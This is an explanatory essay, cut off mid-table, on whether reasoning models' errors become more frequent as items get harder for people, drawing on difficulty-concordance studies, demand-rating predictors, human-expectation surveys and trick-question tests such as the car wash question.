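# Whether the errors of reasoning models track human-perceived difficulty

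## What it means for errors to track human difficulty

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Many people now use them for mathematics, programming and research, and because the models make mistakes, users have to decide which answers to check. Most users expect of a model what they expect of other people, that someone who solves hard problems can manage the easy ones. This expectation is useful only if a model's errors become more frequent as problems get harder for people. Testing whether they do requires defining "harder for people" and specifying what a user hopes to predict.

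### From language models to reasoning models

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far. An ordinary language model starts answering immediately, while a reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought, in which it may set up an equation, try a method, test the result and start over. Its answer then depends on the trace as well as the question. A longer trace, counted in tokens, means more computation on that question.

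Ordinary models will also write out steps if the user asks for them. Reasoning models differ mainly in their training, which usually relies on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines this as training on tasks whose outcomes can be verified, such as mathematical problems. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, depends on people's judgements of the model's answers.

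*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the procedure in detail for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The prompt asks for reasoning between one pair of tags and an answer between another. The model writes sixteen attempts at each training question. A program then rewards each attempt for a correct final answer and, with equal weight, for the correct format. It does not reward individual reasoning steps. Training makes the model more likely to produce the text of attempts whose reward is above the group's average. During training, the responses grew steadily longer, and accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

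This calculation depends on how often the model succeeds on a question, not how often people do. If all sixteen attempts earn the same reward, none is above average, so the comparison favours none of them. Errors may still track human difficulty for other reasons, for instance because some problems need more steps or rarer knowledge whoever attempts them, but the reward doesn't guarantee it.

Developers also let users adjust how much a model reasons. Anthropic's *Effort*, a page of documentation for its Claude models, lists five levels from low to max and calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". On the same problem, a lower level produces less thinking. Users cannot turn thinking off in Claude Fable 5.2, but they can in the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, except at the two highest levels. OpenAI's settings range from none to max, depending on the model. The amount of reasoning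 also varies with the question. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company's models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks, and according to Anthropic's *adaptive thinking*, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at the lowest level.

Findings about a model's errors therefore apply only to the setting at which the model was tested. At a low setting, the model may do very little reasoning on a question that looks simple but contains a trap.

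### Measuring difficulty for people

Researchers measure how hard an item (a single question or task) is for people in at least three ways. They can ask people to judge its difficulty, count how many people get it wrong, or time how long people take. Strictly, only the first measures human-perceived difficulty. The other two are often used as proxies for it, but the three measures can disagree.

How difficult a problem seems can differ widely from how often people get it wrong. In a well-known arithmetic puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents. In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) asked respondents to estimate what percentage of others would solve the puzzle. Those who had answered 10 cents guessed 92%, and those who had answered correctly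 guessed 62%, which was still a considerable overestimate. Both groups thought the puzzle was easier than it was, especially the group that got it wrong.

In *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer (2016) gave 158 students in Cologne a version with a postcard and a pen, along with other problems, and recorded their errors and response times. In one of the other problems, 60 machines make 60 bricks in 100 minutes, and students had to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 bricks (the answer is 100 minutes). In another, 5 machines make 5 car tyres in 5 minutes, and students had to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 tyres (5 minutes, though 100 is tempting).

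| Problem | Median time | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Postcard and pen | 29 seconds | 42% |
| Bricks | 37 seconds | 22% |
| Tyres | 22 seconds | 28% |

Of the three problems, the bricks took people the longest, but the postcard led to the most errors. The small difference in errors between the bricks and the tyres was not statistically significant. A model that failed only on the postcard would look well aligned with human difficulty measured by errors and less so measured by time, and its failure would baffle a user who judged difficulty by impression.

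Each measure has weaknesses. Error rates depend on who takes the test. On Frederick's three-item test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem, the average score was 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 0.57 at the University of Toledo. Error rates also rise when one test item combines several simple tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ten simple additions that count as correct only if all ten are right. A person who gets 2% of additions wrong would fail this item about 18% of the time, even though each addition is as easy as it would be on its own.

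The time people take to answer a question includes the time they spend reading it. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, timed 120 people on 160 short reasoning items and found a correlation of 0.669 between response time and item length. Human time is nevertheless prominent in AI evaluation because it is the basis of time horizons, which express an AI system's ability as the time humans take to complete the tasks it can do.

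*Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage, 2026) tested whether surface features of a text, such as sentence length or rare words, indicate its difficulty. In a set of sentence pairs labelled by several annotators, these features had virtually no correlation with disagreement among the annotators, or with how hard the items were for three small language models to learn. The annotators' disagreement did correlate with how hard the items were for the models. The models are old and the study covers one dataset, so it serves mainly as a warning against treating complicated wording as a sign of a hard task.

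### Difficulty concordance and the safe region

Difficulty concordance is the degree to which a model's errors become more frequent as items get harder for people. A 2024 study in *Nature* popularized the term. A common measure is a rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when the model more often misses the items that people find harder. Its value applies only to the measure of human difficulty used to calculate it.

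A safe region is a range of low difficulty where users can rely on a model because it makes no errors, or none that people overlook. The second condition is weaker because it allows errors on easy items as long as users catch them.

Consider two invented models that answer the same ten items, which people have ranked from easiest (1) to hardest (10).

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
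|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Model B | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |

Both models score 70%. The rank correlation between difficulty and error is 0.80 for A and −0.04 for B. A's correlation is below 1 only because an answer is either right or wrong, while difficulty has ten levels. A user of model A who has time to check three answers can find every error by checking the three hardest questions. Model B's failures are random, so checking any three answers finds 0.9 errors on average, and only checking all ten is sure to find every error. A user of model A can also estimate the chance of failure on a new question from how hard it seems, whereas for model B the best estimate remains 30%, however easy the question is.

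Real benchmark scores do not show this difference. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody can use DeepSeek-R1's average of 79.8% on AIME to make an informed estimate of whether it will solve a particular AIME problem, even if they know the problem is very easy or very difficult.

Ten items are also too few to establish a safe region. Three random failures would fall on the three hardest items only once in 120 times, so model A's pattern is decent evidence of concordance. Its seven successes on the easier items are much weaker evidence of safety, because at 95% confidence they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 35%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 easy items without an error. Showing that a model "never fails" on easy questions therefore takes far more data than showing that it fails less often on them.

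### What a user may want to predict

Difficulty concordance helps predict which items a model will fail, but it is not the only possible guide. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to rate 16,108 test items on 18 scales, including quantitative reasoning, several fields of knowledge and how unusual the item is. From these ratings they predicted whether particular models would succeed on particular items, more accurately than predictors that work from the raw text, especially on new kinds of task. Errors can therefore be predictable to a specialist with the right scales but not to a layperson. For example, if a model failed on every word with a double letter, its errors would be entirely regular but would still puzzle anyone who expected it to fail on hard words.

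Failures also differ in whether they recur when the user asks the same question again. Models usually pick tokens with some element of chance, so the same question can lead to different traces and answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME was 77.9% for a single run but 86.7% when the developers took the most common answer from repeated runs. Voting would not have helped if every failure had recurred identically, so some failures were accidents of a single run, though others remained after voting. A second run can expose an accidental error but will tend to confirm a recurrent one, and a user who takes agreement between runs as proof will then be more confident in a wrong answer. Neither kind of error depends on difficulty. Model B's three failures might move to other items on a second run or stay where they are.

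Finally, a user may want to know whether they would notice a wrong answer. The bat-and-ball puzzle suggests that they may not, even when the arithmetic is trivial. In *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Mata (2023) had students rate their confidence in each of their answers from 1 to 9. They were about as confident in wrong answers to puzzles of this type as in correct answers to general-knowledge questions. The students were rating their own answers rather than a model's, but someone who finds "10 cents" obvious is unlikely to object when a model gives the same answer. Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers behind the *Nature* study, said more broadly in AlphaGalileo's news release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that people rely too much on models and fail to recognise incorrect results at different levels of difficulty.

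### Why correlation does not rule out errors on easy items

A correlation between errors and difficulty shows that errors rise from easy items to hard ones, but not how common they are on the easy items. Suppose a user asks a model 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and the model fails on 2% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones. The error rate is twenty times as high on hard questions, which is strong concordance, and the model makes 18 errors on easy questions and 40 on hard ones. If the user therefore checks only the hard answers and catches nine in ten of the errors there, 4 errors remain on hard questions and all 18 remain on easy ones. The more the user's reliance on concordance seems justified, the less reason they see to check the easy answers, which contain most of the remaining errors.

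Test results also show that a model can share people's order of difficulty without sharing their level of accuracy. *The Shared Word* (2026) compared language models with people on Dutch word puzzles and grouped the items by how many of three human judgements were correct. The accuracy of Aya Expanse 32B, an open model, rose with each additional correct judgement, from 17.8% on the items that all three missed to 46.8% on the items that all three got right. It still failed on more than half of the easiest group, so it was not reliable on any group. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its maximum setting, solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgements had missed, so human failure on an item is a poor reason to expect such a model to fail.

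An overall correlation can hide individual items on which people and models differ sharply. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared the results of 39 language model configurations, with and without thinking, with the success rates of 10,000 players per puzzle in the *New York Times* Spelling Bee. Players form words from seven letters, one of them compulsory. Models tended to miss the words that more people missed, with modest correlations of 0.28 to 0.42. Yet 91% of players found "data", while 94% of model attempts missed it. The results for "papa" and "toon" were similar.

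The exact figures need some caution because players could use hints, and 30 of the 39 configurations were small Qwen3 models from 2025, half of them with thinking switched off. The miss rates therefore don't show how the strongest current systems would perform. The kind of error is still instructive. None of the models' final lists contained a word with a forbidden letter, which a reader could have spotted at a glance. But a user would notice that "data" was missing only by thinking of the word independently.

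## The 2024 Nature study and its extension to reasoning models

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) popularized the term "difficulty concordance". It appeared in September 2024, about two weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The study tested 32 older models, none of them reasoning models: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from the BigScience research collaboration. Its results show how errors related to human-perceived difficulty before extended reasoning became common. The same group later looked for the same problems in o1.

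### How the study measured difficulty

The models date from 2020 to 2023. Some had learned only to continue text. Developers had trained the others further to follow instructions, often with human feedback, and the researchers call these "shaped-up" models. The LLaMA and BLOOM families include nine pairs of models that differ only in this extra training, so the researchers could separate its effect from the effect of model size.

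The models answered questions in five domains. Each question came in 15 different wordings, and the whole experiment produced about 4.2 million answers.

| Domain | Task | Items | Stand-in for human difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another city | 2,341 | How little known the given city is |
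| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | Human difficulty ratings |
| Transforms | Reformat, extract or rearrange information | 730 | Amount of text and of editing |

To choose these stand-ins, the researchers asked people, mostly non-experts, how hard they expected items to be. They picked the features that best matched the participants' expectations and converted them to a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 50 means participants would expect half of people to fail. The three-letter anagram "efe" scores 18, the sum of 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and a typical seven-letter anagram scores 50.

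The scale therefore estimates human-perceived difficulty, but outside the science domain it uses a formula. For example, two anagrams of the same length get the same score even if one solution is a common word and the other is rare.

Low difficulty also means different things in different domains. One locality question asks for the largest city less than 27 km from Toronto. Its difficulty score is 92, the lowest of the paper's three locality examples, so participants would expect nearly everyone to get it wrong. Because most people may find even the "easiest" locality questions hard, short anagrams and small additions are a better test of whether models fail where people expect success.

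### Higher error rates on harder items, but no safe region

Accuracy fell as difficulty rose in every model. Difficulty correlated strongly with accuracy except for the BLOOM models on addition. For a given type of task, then, a person's sense of which items are hard helped predict where these models would fail more often.

Human-perceived difficulty was a poor predictor of where the models would make no errors. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest difficulty level. GPT-4 did better than its predecessor GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect from low to medium difficulty.

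The high correlations are consistent with this. The researchers sorted the items in each domain into 30 groups by difficulty and compared the groups' average accuracy, so even a steady decline from 80% in the easiest group to 20% in the hardest would give a perfect negative rank correlation.

Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty concordance with a stricter metric called generality. It is highest when a model succeeds on everything up to a certain difficulty and fails on everything beyond it, and low when accuracy declines gradually. The shaped-up models were more accurate than the raw ones but, by this measure, less concordant with human difficulty.

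Early models were inaccurate but highly predictable. They failed on sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody used them for addition. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, which encouraged people to use them as calculators, but they could fail on "Add 3913 and 92" and succeed on "3913 + 92 =". The researchers checked whether better wording would create a range of difficulty in which users could rely on the models. Shaped-up models were less sensitive to wording overall, but wording still affected some results at every level of difficulty. Some wordings that reduced errors on hard items increased them on easy ones, so a user who chose a wording because it worked on a hard problem could get more errors on simple ones.

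The researchers suggest that developers had been pursuing higher benchmark scores, in which a correct answer to a hard item counts as much as one to an easy item. Training data may also have contained a growing share of difficult examples. The researchers did not test either explanation.

### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

Most benchmarks count an answer as right or wrong. Zhou and colleagues added a third category, avoidance, which covers refusals, admissions of ignorance and text that does not answer the question. From the smallest GPT-3 model to text-davinci-003, a shaped-up model from 2022, avoidance fell sharply and wrong answers largely took its place. Avoidance rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared in GPT-4. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, but less strongly. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all* quotes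 José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, as saying that models now answer almost everything, which means "more correct, but also more incorrect" answers.

Accuracy and the number of wrong answers can both rise when a model avoids fewer questions. Suppose an older model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while a newer one answers 60 correctly and gets 40 wrong. Both accuracy and the number of wrong answers have doubled. If the newer model's wrong answers also look plausible, its users lose the warning that the older model's non-answers provided.

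Much of the older models' avoidance consisted of text that nobody could interpret as an answer, while the shaped-up models more often avoided a question with a reply such as "I don't know". The older models' avoidance therefore doesn't show that they were better at detecting questions they couldn't answer, but a user can still see that an incoherent reply has failed.

Avoidance would be most useful if it increased with difficulty, because a model that declined all the hardest questions would give no wrong answers to them. The researchers found only a few weak positive correlations between avoidance and difficulty. Errors became more frequent on hard items, but avoidance mostly did not increase enough to offset them, so there was no range of difficulty, low or high, in which the models were unlikely to make errors.

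### Whether people caught the errors

A region can still be safe if people notice the errors in it. In a second survey, participants judged whether model outputs were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake was accepting a wrong answer as correct. Participants did this rarely enough for safe use only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, where checking an answer is usually simple. Futurism reported that participants misjudged the accuracy of answers between 10% and 40% of the time.

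Participants could recognize hard items as hard, but they still often accepted wrong answers to them. Recognizing difficulty protects users only if they then check more carefully or reject more answers, and participants in this survey did not do so enough to offset the rising error rate. Most participants were non-experts, however, and a chemist would presumably catch more of the wrong answers to graduate chemistry questions.

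In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), Andreas Kaltenbrunner, an outside researcher at the Open University of Catalonia, objected that anagrams, additions and geographical questions are particularly difficult for language models, and doubted that many people use the models for them. This is a fair reason not to treat the study's error rates as those of everyday use. It is a weaker objection to the finding that models can fail where people expect them to succeed, because such failures should appear on tasks that are easy for people and hard for models. GPT and LLaMA models also failed on easy items in the transforms domain, which is closer to ordinary work and includes tasks such as extracting the domain from an email address.

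### The o1 examples

Kaltenbrunner thought o1, as a reasoning model, might reduce some of these problems. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid had already tried some of the paper's example prompts on o1-preview by hand. He told Science Media Centre Spain that it did significantly better on problems where GPT-4 had failed. The study's authors had cautioned that models with sophisticated reasoning techniques might behave differently.

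In an online document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues then collected dozens of examples from newer models, including o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. They looked for pairs of items from the same domain in which a model solved the harder item and failed on the easier one. In one pair, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy".

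The first anagram has 19 letters and the second has five. Published values for other anagrams imply that these two would score about 99 and 32 on the study's difficulty scale. Most people would therefore find the result surprising, although a score of 32 means that participants would expect about a third of people to fail even on the short one. "Mummy" needs three m's and one y, while the scrambled word has two of each. Counting the letters reveals the error, but a user who only looks for a familiar word of the right length may miss it.

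The document also includes failures on items from the most difficult 1% of a domain. On these items, o1-mini and o1-preview usually spent between 50 and more than 140 seconds before giving a wrong answer, when the researchers would have preferred them to decline. In these cases, users could not tell from a long wait whether the model had succeeded.

Zhou and colleagues call the examples anecdotal, and similar ones could be found for almost any model that fails some easy items and solves some hard ones. Suppose a model solves 99 of 100 five-letter anagrams and 10 of 100 nineteen-letter ones, so that its errors follow human difficulty very closely. Someone could still pair its one easy failure with each of its ten hard successes and present ten pairs like the one above.

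The pairs show that o1-preview sometimes fails on short anagrams, but not how often it fails, whether it fails less than GPT-4, or whether it would repeat the error on a second attempt. The researchers write in the description of their code, available through Ecosyste.ms' *llm-reliability*, that the problems "still persist" in the o1 models. That is correct if it means that such errors still occur, but the examples give no reason to think that they are as common as before. Haya Coll's informal test is also skewed by its choice of examples, but toward improvement, because he started from problems that GPT-4 had failed, on which a different model could hardly do worse. Measuring the change requires giving the same items to people and to reasoning models and counting all the results, as several studies from 2025 and 2026 did.

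### Rating what an item demands

Several members of the group took a different approach in *General Scales*, which first circulated in 2025 and appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The 2024 study had used a separate measure of difficulty for each domain, so it could not show whether a hard anagram was harder than a hard science question, or what either required. *General Scales* instead rates test items on 18 scales, giving a profile of demands for any text-based task.

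Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two rate how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would need to read and complete it. A rubric describes each level from 0 to 5+ and gives three example items per level. The "Sally-Anne" problem, in which Sally looks for a marble where she left it because she does not know that Anne has moved it, may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The researchers added a nineteenth rating for how hard it is to guess the answer, since a model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck.

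OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to all the items, which came from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample of the items and then agreed on common ratings. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4o's agreement with these common ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement.

The five raters judged how much of a particular ability an item requires, not how difficult people perceive it to be, and nobody asked a wider group how likely they would be to fail on it. Required ability and perceived difficulty can differ considerably. A question about an obscure fact may need very little reasoning, yet almost everyone may get it wrong. Many people also fail the bat-and-ball puzzle, which needs only elementary arithmetic.

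### Success curves for reasoning models

The researchers ran 15 models on the rated items. Six were reasoning models: o1, o1-mini and four smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model. For each model and each scale, they plotted the success rate against the level of demand. To keep other difficulties from distorting the result, they used only items whose ratings on the other scales did not exceed the level being plotted. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the points. A model's ability on a scale is essentially the level at which its chance of success is 50%.

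Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and an average accuracy of 62% on the items used to calculate it. If the researchers had added many more copies of the hardest items, the average would have dropped below 40%, but the success rate at each level, and therefore the ability, would have stayed the same. Ability thus depends less than a benchmark score does on the mix of easy and hard questions.

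Reasoning models had clearly higher abilities in quantitative and logical reasoning. They also did better at identifying relevant information and at understanding other minds, although only about 300 items tested the latter. On these two scales they still had some success at the highest levels of demand, while the other models generally reached their limit around level 4. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a general audience, adds that GPT-5 shows gains similar to those of o1 and that performance still declines as demands increase. Extended reasoning thus seems to have raised the level of demand at which models begin to fail without removing the decline.

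The curves are less reassuring about easy items. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters had abilities of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. A typical item in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires only 2, 1 and 0 on those scales. Zhou and colleagues point out that this explains why the model scored 90.5% on GSM8K but only 13.3% on the hard version of the OlymMATH benchmark. But the model still got nearly one in ten GSM8K problems wrong, even though its abilities were far above what they typically required. Faulty items or grading errors may account for some of these failures, but the rest would be errors at the difficulty levels where users feel safest.

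An S-shaped curve is also poorly suited to finding such errors, because it can slope in only one direction. If a model failed on a particular cluster of simple items, the curve would flatten or shift slightly but would not show the cluster. The researchers also assumed that success falls to zero at a very high level of demand, and gave this assumption half the weight in the fit. The data points provide the evidence for a decline within the tested levels, but the curve's smoothness comes partly from the method.

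### Predicting success on new items

For each of the 15 models, the researchers trained a simple statistical predictor that uses an item's 19 ratings to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. They tested each predictor in three increasingly demanding ways: on new items from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the training data, and on whole benchmarks left out of the training data.

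Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen item the model solved than to one it failed. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance, which is the value that a model's average accuracy would get as a predictor. The table shows results from Zhou and colleagues for four reasoning models and three others.

| Model | Reasoning model | Accuracy | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
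|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 71.3% | 0.882 | 0.852 | 0.826 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | No | 68.3% | 0.870 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | No | 46.3% | 0.820 | 0.799 | 0.786 |
| o1 | Yes | 84.3% | 0.853 | 0.811 | 0.710 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 77.0% | 0.860 | 0.837 | 0.728 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled, 32B | Yes | 74.8% | 0.841 | 0.812 | 0.703 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled, 7B | Yes | 55.5% | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.676 |

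On familiar tasks, the errors of reasoning models were nearly as predictable as those of the other models, but they were less predictable on new benchmarks, which were kinds of test the predictor had not been trained on. AUROC measures how often the predictor ranks a solved item above a failed one. On new benchmarks it was 0.83 for GPT-4o, 0.06 lower than on familiar tasks, and 0.71 for o1, a drop of 0.14.

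The researchers attribute the lower values on unfamiliar material mainly to gaps in the data. The benchmarks cover different combinations of demands and contain few items hard enough to challenge the best models. The shortage of hard items might explain the result for o1, which failed on only 16% of the battery. It is a weaker explanation for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which failed on 44% of items. Its value still fell by 0.14, compared with 0.03 for the less accurate Llama-3.2-11B. This suggests that something about reasoning models or their training makes their errors depend less on the rated demands, or depend on them differently across benchmarks. Six reasoning models, four of them closely related, are too few to say which.

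Predictions were more reliable for groups of items than for single items. On new benchmarks, predicted and actual success rates for o1 differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points. A predictor can therefore correctly estimate that a model will solve 85 of 100 items while identifying only moderately well which 15 it will miss. The overall success rate may be enough for someone deciding whether to use a model at all, but a user deciding which answers to check needs to know which items the model is likely to get wrong.

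Microsoft describes the method as about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, which was measured on familiar tasks and is not a percentage of correct predictions. Neither number applies to reasoning models on unfamiliar benchmarks.

Even so, on new benchmarks, predictions based on the demand ratings scored an average of 0.75 across all 15 models, against 0.69 for a language model that the researchers had trained to predict success from the text of the question. Six of the scales predicted success about as well as the full set. A software tool could use such ratings to warn people about risky questions or to send those questions to a different model. Without the ratings, people must rely on their own impression of a question and what they have seen the model do before.

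### How people generalise from one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form such expectations. They use the term "human generalization function" for how people revise their beliefs about whether a model can answer one question after seeing its answer to another. In their online survey, respondents first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw a model's response to a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

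For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, respondents did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore used the language model BERT to find pairs that were more likely to produce a change, and concentrated the survey on those. BERT could also predict from the text of the questions when people would change their estimates, which indicates that people generalise in consistent ways.

Consistent expectations can still be wrong. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of the three types. After trying the first model, the user gives it only the arithmetic questions, and it gets 100% right. After seeing the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, the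 user assumes it can do all three types and gives it all 300 questions, of which it gets 200 right. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question, but its accuracy in use is only 67%. Accuracy in use depends on both which questions a model can answer and which ones people give it, so a better model can have lower accuracy in use if it leads people to give it questions it can't answer.

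The researchers then compared the expectations in their survey with the performance of real models. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes had minor consequences. When the consequences were serious, the trend reversed, and more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them. A cautious user relies on a model only when very confident that it will succeed, so the model's performance on those questions depends on how often that confidence is misplaced. After seeing a few answers, people became overconfident about the largest models.

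Respondents judged an unnamed, hypothetical model after seeing a single answer, and the survey predates o1. Regular users of current reasoning models have seen far more successes and failures, and may have learned to expect odd mistakes. But users of a stronger model also see more impressive successes to generalise from. For example, someone who has watched o1-preview find "electroluminescence" in a jumble of 19 letters has little reason to check its count of the m's in "mummy".

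## The car wash question and other problems people find trivial

The o1-preview anagrams were hand-picked examples, but several groups have since collected questions that look trivial and counted every answer. One such question spread online in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there, but many models recommended walking.

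### The test of 53 models

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question at its default settings. The model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On the first run, 11 of the 53 models chose to drive. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times.

| Correct answers in ten runs | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
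| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5, GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek v3.2 |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, all Llama and Mistral models |

Of the 530 repeat answers, 106 (20%) were correct, almost the same share as on the first run, but some models changed a lot. Perplexity's Sonar was right the first time and wrong in all ten repeats, while GLM-4.7 was wrong the first time and right in six of ten. Asking again would not have exposed the error in the 32 models that never chose to drive.

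Most of the wrong answers were based on the argument that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Some correct answers were no better reasoned. Sonar's one correct answer relied on the claim that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving. With only two options, a model can easily choose the right one for a reason unrelated to washing the car.

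Reasoning seems to have helped in some cases. Grok-4-1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, was right only twice, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small older model without extended reasoning, was right all ten times. One question isn't enough to show how much reasoning helps in general.

Wunderlich published the test for Opper, a vendor that gives developers access to many models through one service, and the article recommends Opper's own tools as a remedy for such errors. This commercial interest is a reason for some caution about the article's wider claims, such as that the result is a bad sign for business software. The counts are easier to trust, since Opper released the data from every run and anyone can repeat the test.

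### How trivial the question is for people

The article begins by saying that any human instinctively knows the answer. To check, Wunderlich had the company Rapidata put the same question, with the same two options, to about 10,000 people. Only 71.5% chose to drive. Seven of the 53 models did better than that and 46 did worse. (The article says 48, which doesn't fit its own scores.)

The 10,000 participants' error rate of 28.5% is about the same as the Cologne students' on the tyre puzzle, which psychologists use because it has a tempting wrong answer. Some participants may have tapped a button without reading the question. If everyone who read it answered correctly and everyone else chose at random, 57% of participants would have to have not read it. That seems like a lot, so the short distance probably misled some people too, but attentive readers would presumably do better than 71.5%.

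Whether the question is trivial therefore depends on how difficulty is measured. Nobody asked the participants how hard they found it, but people shared it online because the answer seemed obvious, so its human-perceived difficulty is probably very low. By error rate, it is moderately tricky. A model's wrong answer will shock only users who see the catch.

Other collections of "trivial" questions often lack even this much human data. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 brainteasers, five in each of 20 categories. In one, a boat needs repairs, and the choice is whether to walk or sail it to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. In another, someone's internet connection is down, and the choice is whether to google the problem or call the provider. Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for humans but acknowledges having no formal human baseline.

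Of eight Claude and GPT models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did best, at 80.3%, and GPT-4o and its smaller version did worst, at 39.7%. Average accuracy was 40% on questions like the car wash one, in which an object must be brought along, tied with one other category for the lowest. Extended thinking raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by 3.3.

Tang also reports that thinking made some categories worse, by up to 27 points. This is weak evidence that extra reasoning causes errors. The paper mentions ten runs per question, but its totals of 300 answers per model imply three, which leaves 15 answers per category. Three answers are then enough to change a category's score by 20 points. A human test would also have helped determine whether the three questions that no model ever got right are traps that catch every model or bad questions.

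### Knowledge that models have and do not use

A model that recommends walking to the car wash might lack the relevant knowledge, or have it and fail to apply it. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, appeared in July 2026 and consists of 1,145 requests for help with a plan that cannot work. The requests include numbers that may prompt the model to start calculating.

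The items contain four kinds of obstacle. In some, a tool lacks a property it needs, as when someone wants to carry water in a slotted spoon. In others, the setting is wrong (refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station), the plan is impossible because of time or biology (buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain), or a lookalike replaces the real thing (paying with a photograph of banknotes). To pass, a model must point out the obstacle and decline to work out the plan. This is stricter than the car wash test, where one of the two options was right.

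The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap on 54.8% of items. Eight models scored below 30%, and the weakest, MiniMax-M2.7, scored 8.8%. Wu and colleagues had another language model sort the responses and found that the models failed in different ways.

| Model | Avoided the trap | Went ahead without objecting | Mentioned the obstacle but went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 31.1% | 13.5% |
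| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 32.4% | 21.7% |
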